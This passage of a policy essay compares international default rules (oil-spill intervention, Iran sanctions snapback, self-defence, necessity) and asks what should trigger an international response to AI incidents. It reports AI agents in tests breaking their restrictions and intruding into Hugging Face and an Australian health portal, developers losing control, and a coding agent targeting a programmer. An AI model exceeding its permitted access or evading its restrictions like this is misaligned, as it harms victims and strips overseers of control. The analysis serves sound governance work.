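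The reef was outside British waters, which then extended only three nautical miles from the coast. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, here Liberia. No treaty allowed Britain to destroy a foreign ship there, and it acted on its own judgement after the other methods had failed. No government protested. Governments evidently thought a coastal country should be able to do this, but also wanted written rules for when it could.

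The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), which came into force in 1975, gives a coastal country the right to take the measures needed to prevent or reduce pollution from a damaged ship. The country may act only if, after a collision, stranding or similar accident, oil poses a "grave and imminent" danger to its coast or related interests and major harm can reasonably be expected. Related interests include fishing, tourism, public health and wildlife. The right does not extend to warships or to other ships that a government is using for non-commercial purposes.

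Before it acts, the country must consult the other states affected, especially the ship's flag state. It must also notify the owners and anyone else it knows to have an interest, and take their views into account. It may consult independent experts from a list maintained by an international shipping organisation. The country does not need the flag state's consent, so the flag state cannot stop the intervention by objecting or failing to respond.

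If the danger requires immediate action, the country may skip the consultations or break them off. It must still do its best to avoid risking lives, and it must promptly report its actions to the states and owners concerned and to the head of the shipping organisation.

The measures must be proportionate to the damage, actual or threatened. To judge this, the country has to consider:

- how much damage is likely, and how probable it is, if nobody acts
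- how likely the measure is to work
- how much damage the measure itself may do

For example, a tanker might be drifting towards a fishing port, with experts putting the chance that it will hit the rocks at 80 percent. A tug could take it out to sea within six hours, well before it reaches the coast, at little risk. Burning the ship would also protect the port, but it would destroy a vessel and cargo worth $100 million. The danger test is probably met, because the harm is serious, close and likely. But proportionality rules out burning the ship, since the tug would protect the port with much less damage. If no tug could arrive in time, the coastal state might be entitled to burn the ship after the crew had left.

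The convention requires a country to pay compensation only for damage caused by measures beyond those reasonably necessary. In this example, the country would owe the owners for the ship it burned when a tug was available. If the two sides cannot agree, either may insist on conciliation and then arbitration. The intervening country may not refuse because the shipowner has not first tried that country's courts.

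These rules let the country in danger act at once, and an arbitrator can review its decision afterwards with the evidence in hand. Because the country must expect to justify itself, it has a reason to keep records and to choose the mildest measure that will work. That incentive depends on the country being able and willing to pay compensation. The threat of having to pay may do less to restrain a government that believes its whole coast is at stake than one that faces a bill for a single tanker.

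The first version of the convention on intervention on the high seas covered only oil. In 1973, governments extended it to a list of other substances, which they have since updated, and to substances with "substantially similar" characteristics, according to *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency, IMO. A coastal state threatened by a new chemical therefore does not have to wait for the next conference before acting, but it has to show that the chemical resembles one on the list.

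The convention was bold, but it solved a fairly narrow problem. A damaged tanker on the high seas is outside any other country's territory, many people can see it, and its cargo is listed in its papers. The convention gives countries no right to enter a foreign port to deal with a leaking ship, however serious the danger.

### Sanctions: silence brings them back

Under the 2015 nuclear deal known as the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions quickly if Iran broke its promises, but under the normal rules this would have required a new Security Council decision, which Russia or China could veto.

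The negotiators responded by changing the question the Council votes on, a mechanism usually called snapback. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any state participating in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

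A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto the relief. Members that oppose the sanctions cannot stop them by veto or delay, because they return without a decision. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Snapback has limits. The state that complained can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved. Companies may carry out contracts they signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, if those contracts complied with the deal and the resolutions. The whole arrangement, including snapback, would expire ten years after the deal took effect unless a state had used the clause by then.

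Under another paragraph, inaction by the Council permitted trade rather than ending sanctions relief. When a commission of the participants recommended letting a country sell Iran certain nuclear goods, the recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. In both cases, the drafters chose the default that would keep that part of the bargain working if the Council could not agree.

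The clause did not specify whether a state that had left the deal could still trigger it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, but on 20 August 2020 his administration notified the Council that Iran was violating it. The administration argued that the United States still counted as a participant because the resolution names it as one and contains no way to remove it. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, arguing that a state that has left a deal no longer participates in it.

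Both readings are defensible. The US argument relies on the resolution's wording, while the objection appeals to its purpose, since the clause was meant for states that still had commitments to keep. The deciding factor was that the resolution gave nobody the job of ruling on whether a notification was valid. The Council's presidents did not put a draft to the vote, which made sense only if the 30 days had never begun. In September the United States declared the sanctions restored. Almost every other government ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

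Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and in August 2025 they used the clause themselves. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the Council voted on 19 September against continuing the relief, that a later attempt to preserve it also failed, and that the sanctions returned on 27 September. The right to use the clause would have lapsed on 18 October, so the Europeans had to act by about mid-September or lose it. Their timing was probably influenced by that deadline as well as by Iran's conduct.

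Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European states had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves, which France denies. In their view, the sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The other side relies on a paragraph under which the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned. Both positions depend on whether the August notification was valid, and there is still nobody to rule on that.

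The dispute has crippled enforcement. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions, and a panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations, but the Council has to agree on the committee's chair and the panel's members. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported that Russia and China still opposed reactivating the committee in September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. They had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

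Two votes in 2026 show how much depends on what happens by default when the Council cannot agree. In March, Russia and China objected to holding a meeting about the sanctions. The Council voted eleven to two to hold it, with two abstentions, and the meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. On 17 September, a proposal to extend the panel's mandate for another year received the same count, but it failed because the two votes against were vetoes.

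Britain's ambassador insisted after that vote that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and she may be legally right. Snapback restored the prohibitions without needing agreement, but it did not restore the means of checking compliance, which did need agreement. A treaty that imposes a duty by default also needs a default rule that keeps the monitors working.

### The default rules compared

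States have the widest right to act alone on their own territory and on the high seas. None of these regimes authorises a state to use force inside another country just because a shared body has failed to decide.

| Regime | Who declares the condition met | What silence means | May a member act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations | The affected government decides whether to notify; WHO's director-general declares an emergency | If the government is silent, WHO can use other sources. If the director-general is silent, there is no emergency and no temporary recommendations | Yes, with health measures under its own law; it must give reasons within 48 hours if it seriously disrupts travel or trade |
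| Nuclear notification convention | The state responsible for the facility | Neighbours get no official warning and must rely on their own monitoring | The convention gives them no special right to intervene |
| 1969 Intervention Convention | The threatened coastal state, subject to later arbitration | The flag state's silence does not prevent action | Yes, on the high seas, if the danger is grave and imminent and the measures are proportionate |
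| Snapback under Resolution 2231 | Any participant state, by notifying the Council; nobody has clear authority to rule on a disputed notification | Sanctions return after 30 days | One participant can start the process, but the sanctions that return are the UN's |

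## What would trigger an international response to an AI incident today?

AI has no equivalent of the WHO's list of diseases or the nuclear notification convention. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not published the conditions for using it. Other governments would have to decide during an incident whom to call and what to ask for.

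### The US-China incident channel

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same two promises but uses the term AI. The difference may be only a preference in wording, but neither government has published a definition, so it is unclear whether the channel covers accidents with smaller or older models.

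The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead both the dialogue and the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that they held a first session on AI during the September round of trade talks. Sharing leaders with the trade talks gives AI a regular place on the agenda of two senior officials, but it may also expose the dialogue to trade disputes.

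Bessent has described the channel in general terms. In September he called it an emergency hotline and hoped the two sides would agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In a speech on 10 November, he said each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

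Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel. Nearly two months later, the business news site EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning. They may have settled some of this in private, but the only response they have publicly promised is a warning, with no condition, deadline or default rule.

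Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce frequent warnings, and each might show a rival something about a model's abilities. Under Chan's threshold, a government could stay silent about a break-in that did little damage.

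Saying nothing about an AI incident can be dangerous even if the damage is small. Suppose an American developer's test agents escape and enter the computers of a Chinese port. The port keeps working, but Chinese investigators see an intrusion from American data centres and have to guess whether it was deliberate. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, the political scientist Christopher LaRoche warned that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A threshold based only on harm would miss this case, so the two governments may also need a threshold for incidents that look hostile.

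### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a red line on how governments use AI. But according to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks included it, so no agreed text defines "major" or says how closely a person must be involved.

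The Chinese and US militaries are building a separate arrangement for crises. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI incident affected both a company and the armed forces, someone would have to decide whether to call one set of officials or both.

The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it, but *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that they had confirmed 27 November. The report appeared before that date, so it cannot confirm that the session took place.

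Anything stricter than a warning channel is unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. Xi told him the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In September Xi had also urged them to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported. Trump thought the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The cooperation Xi wants would probably help the country that is behind more than the one ahead, which partly explains both positions.

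Trump has sometimes sounded less opposed to rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations, though he may have meant national ones. A hotline fits his position either way, because sending a warning does not commit a government to stopping anything. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship would allow.

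### How long Australia waited for a warning

The channel covers only two countries, and the best recent test of cross-border notification involved a third. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records, EconoTimes reported. The company reportedly learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

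On those dates, Australia heard about the intrusion ten to fifteen weeks after it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it. By comparison, a government must tell WHO about a notifiable outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it. The AI laws in California, New York and the EU did not require OpenAI to tell Australia, because they direct reports to their own authorities. The incident may also not have qualified as a critical safety incident in California, because it injured nobody.

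A shorter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI took at least a month to notice the intrusion, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. Australian staff might have noticed the intrusion sooner in their own logs, but they might not have been able to tell that an AI agent was responsible or which company was running it.

A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have had the same problem, because American officials can only pass on what they know. Triolo argued that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The US federal government has relied on a voluntary approach, so it might not learn of an accident at an American company before the foreign victim does.

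### Eight criteria for escalation

The most developed proposal for an international threshold comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper by researchers at the AI governance group Arcadia Impact and The Future Society. They drew up 27 possible considerations from AI laws and incident databases and from rules on health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

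1. Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of this?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Does the incident meet one of three conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a single cluster.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is the harm at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
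6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor chooses one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once. Any other incident normally escalates only if it involves both severe harm and cross-border spread. An incident that doesn't meet that test but has implications for other countries can still lead to an alert.

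The three conditions for immediate escalation are that a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that someone has taken a model's weights out of the developer's possession, or that the developer has lost control of a model. The assessor does not have to wait for evidence of harm. Gomez and colleagues justify this by arguing that there is little time to stop such incidents and that severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody does. A developer that had to confirm harm before reporting a theft might also never report it. It may discover that a thief has copied its weights, but it cannot see what the thief does with them, and police investigating an attack months later may not know that the thief used the model.

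Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the WHO list of diseases. They also followed WHO in leaving out intent, because assessors rarely know it early and countries may need to coordinate on accidents and attacks alike. Leaving out intent would suit the US-China channel, since a government could send a warning before anyone had agreed on whom to blame.

To judge whether damage is permanent, the assessor asks whether people can contain the incident, regain control of the system, repair the affected technology and return society to its earlier condition. A hospital might restore all its computers after an attack and still fail the last test if patients no longer trusted it with their records.

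### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten publicly reported incidents. They escalated five, classed two as alerts and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Severe harm when grouped |
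| Researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe harm when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
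| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written articles | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |

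The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Grouping the images let the assessors consider the total.

But when Gomez and colleagues used the numerical descriptions on their scale, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining these scores. The assessors still treated the combined harm as severe enough to escalate, so the outcome depended on their judgement at the point where the scale was supposed to guide them.

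The loss-of-control condition also needs a clearer definition. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although people were directing the model and Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. That case fits the condition only if a customer's misuse counts as a loss of developer control. The coding agent case triggered only an alert, even though the agent picked its target without human direction and Gomez and colleagues list the case under loss of control. Two officials using the same criteria could easily disagree about such cases.

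The assessors discarded the ricin case at the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although the case might have met the condition about weapons if AI had helped with the plot. An official with a credible but unconfirmed report of this kind might need to warn other countries before establishing whether AI was a cause. The first criterion already records levels of confidence, so a lower standard of proof for the most dangerous cases would be a fairly small change.

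In this walkthrough, the people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents, applied the criteria and judged whether the outcomes were right, with no independent list of correct answers. They varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when an outcome would change. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest exercises with a wider range of participants. Ten prominent incidents also give little idea of how many false alarms the criteria would produce if officials applied them to every report they received.

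### Four faults in the current rules

Gomez and colleagues also used their results to examine the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found four faults. The first is that both laws mostly require developers to report an incident only after it has caused harm. In an emergency this is probably the most serious fault, because other countries may hear about a theft or an escape only after they have lost the chance to contain it.

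The second fault is that both laws assess incidents one at a time. In finance, an EU law known as DORA already makes firms assess computer failures with the same cause together. AI regulators would find this harder, because two developers may each see half of a pattern and have no arrangement for sharing what they know.

The third fault is that some thresholds are difficult to apply. An engineer looking at a computer log has no practical way to tell whether the AI Act's condition about fundamental rights has been met. California's figures for casualties and damage are much clearer, but they exclude moderately serious cases, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The DORA rules offer a middle course, with measures that include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two or more EU countries.

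The fourth fault concerns harm that has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues use OpenAI's figures to estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the presence of this harm were enough to trigger escalation, escalation would be constant. They therefore propose escalating when the level of harm changes abnormally. Banks similarly compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate once the losses pass a set limit. To do this for AI, developers would have to agree on categories of harm and then continuously collect comparable data.

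Better wording of a trigger cannot make up for missing information. Developers see most dangerous events first but have the least reason to report them, so Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue for mandatory reporting. Even complete reports from developers would miss some incidents. National intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which had left no signal in any developer's systems. The paper recommends working out who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding where to put the trigger.

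### The Hugging Face break-in under the eight criteria

The table applies the criteria to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which was not among the ten incidents. Gomez and colleagues did not make this assessment and might answer some of the questions differently.

| Criterion | Answer for the break-in |
|---|---|
| AI causation | Yes; the stolen credentials tied OpenAI's agents to the attack by 20 July |
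| Scope | No obvious exclusion, since both companies are civilian |
| Immediate escalation | Yes, if OpenAI had lost control of the agents |
| Pattern | Yes; agents had got round the same kind of restrictions in May and June |
| Harm | Unauthorised access and stolen data, probably below level 4 |
| Cross-border spread | Probably no need for coordination, because Hugging Face contained the intruders by itself |
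| Permanent damage | No clear sign of any that affected another country |
| Near miss | Yes; other developers run similar tests and could have the same weakness |

The result depends on the third criterion. On one reading, OpenAI could not have stopped the attack, because it had not authorised it and did not know about it for more than a week. The incident then escalates immediately. But OpenAI's staff could have ended the test on 27 June, when they saw agents breaking their restrictions, and they began ending it within hours of the alarm on 19 July. Someone could also reasonably describe this as a failure to supervise agents that the company could still control, in which case the incident would continue to the eighth criterion and end as an alert.

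Escalation seems the better reading. The third criterion is meant to bring in other countries while they can still help, and a developer's ability to stop its agents is of little use to a victim if the developer doesn't know the agents are attacking. An assessor who took the opposite view could wait until the developer had tried and failed to shut the agents down.

The result depends as much on the date chosen as on how the criteria are read. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not yet name the company whose agents were responsible, so it could have only partly answered the first criterion. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised behaviour much earlier, but its staff did not understand how serious it was. The fourth criterion would have been hard to apply fully even on 20 July, because OpenAI reportedly did not learn of the entry into the Australian portal until August.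 That entry may have had a similar cause, which would have made the pattern international.

### What happens after the word "escalate"

Suppose OpenAI had applied the criteria on 20 July and decided to escalate. Neither the paper nor any treaty names a body that must receive that decision. OpenAI could have telephoned the US government, which could have called its allies, but none of them would have had a duty to reply or act by a certain time. The US-China channel did not yet exist. WHO must follow up on a report of an outbreak, and the IAEA must at least pass on a nuclear warning. With no equivalent body for AI, an escalation would in practice be a request for ad hoc action.

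Chatham House's proposal recommends crisis mandates for AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, in addition to its ready-made treaty texts. A mandate could make an institute responsible for receiving a warning and specify what it may do in response. Governments could grant these mandates now under their own laws, without waiting for a treaty. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and diplomats are unlikely to adopt even a finished treaty text that quickly.

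An institute would also need to know when its crisis mandate begins. Researchers at RAND found that no clear threshold exists for a loss-of-control emergency. The eight criteria do not set one either, since they list loss of control as a condition without a way to measure it.

One possible measurement is whether a developer can stop every copy of a system within an hour of trying. An institute could check this from the developer's records and test it in advance with unannounced drills. OpenAI would have failed in July, when it took ten days to shut down every version of the research model. But the hour would have started only when OpenAI tried to stop the agents, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. The institute would therefore need a second condition for agents that have broken into someone else's computers without their developer noticing, and the victim would have to be able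 to report the break-in.

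## May a state act alone across borders?

Suppose a company in state B builds AI agents and runs them on rented servers in state C. During a test, the agents break into hospital networks in state A and disable them. Patients begin to die, and the agents return whenever technicians restore a computer. The company cannot stop them. A reports the attack, but B's government calls it a matter for the company, C's government does not reply, and the UN Security Council does not act because B, a permanent member, would veto any decision.

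A's government could protest, block internet traffic from the servers, hack into the servers and disable them, or bomb the building they are in. International law allows protests and blocking fairly freely and forbids the bombing in almost all circumstances. Lawyers disagree most about disabling the servers remotely, which may be the only measure that works without killing anyone.

### Force and self-defence

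The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, so it continues if the Council does nothing.

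The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. Many governments accept that a computer operation can qualify if it does the kind of damage bombs do. Dozens of deaths in A's hospitals might meet that standard. But nobody meant to attack A, and lawyers have not settled whether an accident can be an armed attack.

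Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The classic test of necessity comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers who accept self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun usually start from this formula.

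A has a further problem if it wants to use force in C, because C has attacked nobody. Some governments argue that a victim may strike attackers inside another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The United States made this argument to the Security Council in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Supporters of the doctrine say a state should not have to endure attacks just because its neighbour cannot control its own territory.

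Mexico and Brazil are among the governments that have objected to the doctrine. The Charter does not mention it, and the state that wants to strike decides for itself whether the other state is unable to act. The International Court has not settled the matter. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in the Congo because Uganda had not shown that the Congolese government was responsible for the attacks by rebels there. It left open what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

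### Countermeasures

A state that cannot use force may still be able to take a countermeasure, an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but that the law permits because the other state broke an obligation first. The rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

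Under these rules, a state may take a countermeasure only to make the other state stop its breach or repair the damage. The injured state must first demand this. Normally it must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without doing either. The countermeasure may not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

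A therefore has to show that B or C has broken an obligation. The agents belong to a private company, so their actions are not automatically acts of B's government. A could rely on a 1949 case in which the International Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. C has arguably broken this duty if it knows from A which servers are attacking the hospitals and could disconnect them but does not. But governments disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a similar rule in a list of voluntary norms.

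A 1997 ruling by the International Court shows how strictly it may judge proportionality. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water to a power plant on its own territory. The Court held that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was out of proportion to the injury. A could likewise have a valid complaint against C and still break the law if its response was disproportionate.

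### The plea of necessity

A cannot justify its action as a countermeasure if C has done nothing wrong, perhaps because C's officials tried to find the servers and failed. Article 25 of the Commission's articles still excuses A for breaking an obligation if A has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.

The Danube case is also the main judgment on this plea. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams, locks and a power plant at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It pleaded "ecological necessity" because it feared for the region's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water.

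The International Court of Justice accepted that customary law recognises necessity, but only as a rare exception. A state must meet every condition, and it "is not the sole judge" of whether it has done so. The Court used an earlier draft of Article 25 with nearly the same conditions. The table shows the Court's findings and how the conditions apply to A's plan to disable the servers.

| Condition | The Court's view of Hungary's plea | The hospital case |
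|---|---|---|
| The state is protecting an essential interest | Met; the environment counts, and the state's survival need not be at stake | Met; patients are dying |
| The danger is grave and imminent | Not met; the feared damage was mostly long-term and uncertain | Met while the attacks continue |
| The act is the only way to protect the interest | Not met; Hungary could have added gravel to the riverbed or purified river water for Budapest | Met only if blocking and repairs have failed and nobody else can stop the agents in time |
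| The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state (Article 25 adds other affected states and the international community) | The Court did not need to decide | Depends on what else the servers do |
| The state has not contributed to the situation | Not met; Hungary had helped to bring it about | Probably met, unless A's own failings played a substantial part |
| The obligation does not itself rule out the plea | Not in dispute before the Court | No obvious obstacle |
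| The act does not breach a peremptory norm, a fundamental rule that allows no exceptions | Not in dispute before the Court | No obvious obstacle for a remote operation; a serious one for bombing |

The condition of having no alternative is strict. The Court counted purifying the water as an alternative even though it would have cost more than stopping the dam. A therefore cannot hack into C's servers merely because this is cheaper than rebuilding the hospitals' networks. It must also consider help from other states and international organisations. The Security Council's failure to act strengthens A's case only if A has tried the other options or had no time to do so.

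The Court's treatment of danger matters even more for AI. It held that scientific uncertainty could not by itself establish a peril, and that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. A committee of Hungary's Academy of Sciences had written in June 1989 that predicting the ecological effects would take at least five years of monitoring. But the Court accepted that a distant danger can be "imminent" if it is already certain and inevitable when the state acts.

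This makes necessity a much better defence for a state responding to an event than for one responding to a capability. A has logs and casualties as evidence. If it had disabled the same servers a month earlier because B's agents had done well on a hacking test, it could only have inferred what the agents might do, and the plea would probably have failed even if the inference was correct.

A successful plea of necessity does not cancel the obligation. The state must comply again once the danger has passed, and it may owe compensation. Hungary acknowledged before the Court that necessity would not release it from its duty to compensate its partner. A might therefore have to pay the other customers of C's hosting company even if necessity justified A's operation. By contrast, the 1969 oil-spill convention requires the intervening state to pay only for damage from excessive measures.

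### From a protest to a bomb

A's protest is lawful, and it also helps A justify stronger measures. If A sends C the servers' addresses and the hospitals' logs, C can no longer claim that it did not know. If A also asks C to disconnect the servers within two hours, it has made the demand that must come before a countermeasure.

Blocking the servers' traffic at A's own borders is lawful too, because A is controlling its own networks. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets members cut off private communications that appear dangerous to their security. It also lets them suspend international service if they notify the other members. A trade agreement might promise C's companies access to A's market, but such agreements usually have exceptions for security. Blocking may not work, however, since the agents may attack through other countries or from computers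 they have already taken over inside A.

States disagree about whether disabling the servers remotely is lawful. The British government has argued that international law does not specifically prohibit entering computers in another country unless the operation amounts to force or coercive interference in that state's affairs. On that view, A may need no legal excuse. France considers that an intrusion into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty. If France is right, A must justify the operation as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity.

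A's case is strongest if it suspends only the agents' accounts, leaves all data intact, and restores access once the company has regained control. The case is much weaker if A wipes servers that also run C's ambulance service. Wiping them would probably be disproportionate as a countermeasure, and a plea of necessity would fail because A had seriously harmed an essential interest of C. If the agents have copied themselves to servers in a fourth country, A needs a separate justification for acting there.

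Bombing the building is unlawful on most views. Countermeasures may not involve force. Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally regard at least the ban on aggression as one. That leaves self-defence, for which A would have to show that an unintended attack by software is an armed attack, that A may use force in C over something C did not do, and that nothing milder would work. A few lawyers might accept all this if hundreds of patients were dying, C had refused to help and a remote operation had failed. But a government that can locate the building precisely enough to bomb it can usually find a way to cut its cables or power, and it would have to explain why it did not.

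### What states have tried when the Council is blocked

These rules give A no extra rights when the Security Council fails to act. Governments and lawyers have long looked for a substitute for Council action, mostly in response to wars and massacres.

The oldest attempt is the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, which the United States promoted during the Korean War to get round Soviet vetoes. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly may take up the matter at once. It can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

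The Council can call such a session by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. In February 2022, it called one on Russia's invasion of Ukraine even though Russia voted against it. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly set up a peacekeeping force that entered Egypt with Egypt's consent.

In the hospital case, the Assembly could urge every state to block the agents' traffic and urge C to disconnect the servers. This would make it harder for C to ignore A. But an Assembly recommendation does not bind C, and most lawyers doubt that it can legalize force that the Charter otherwise forbids. Nearly 200 governments would also have to debate the text while the attacks continued.

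In March 1999, NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia without seeking the Assembly's approval. Yugoslav forces were attacking and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Council had described the situation as a threat to peace, but Russia and China opposed authorising force. Two days after the bombing began, Russia proposed a Council resolution condemning it, but the resolution failed by three votes to twelve.

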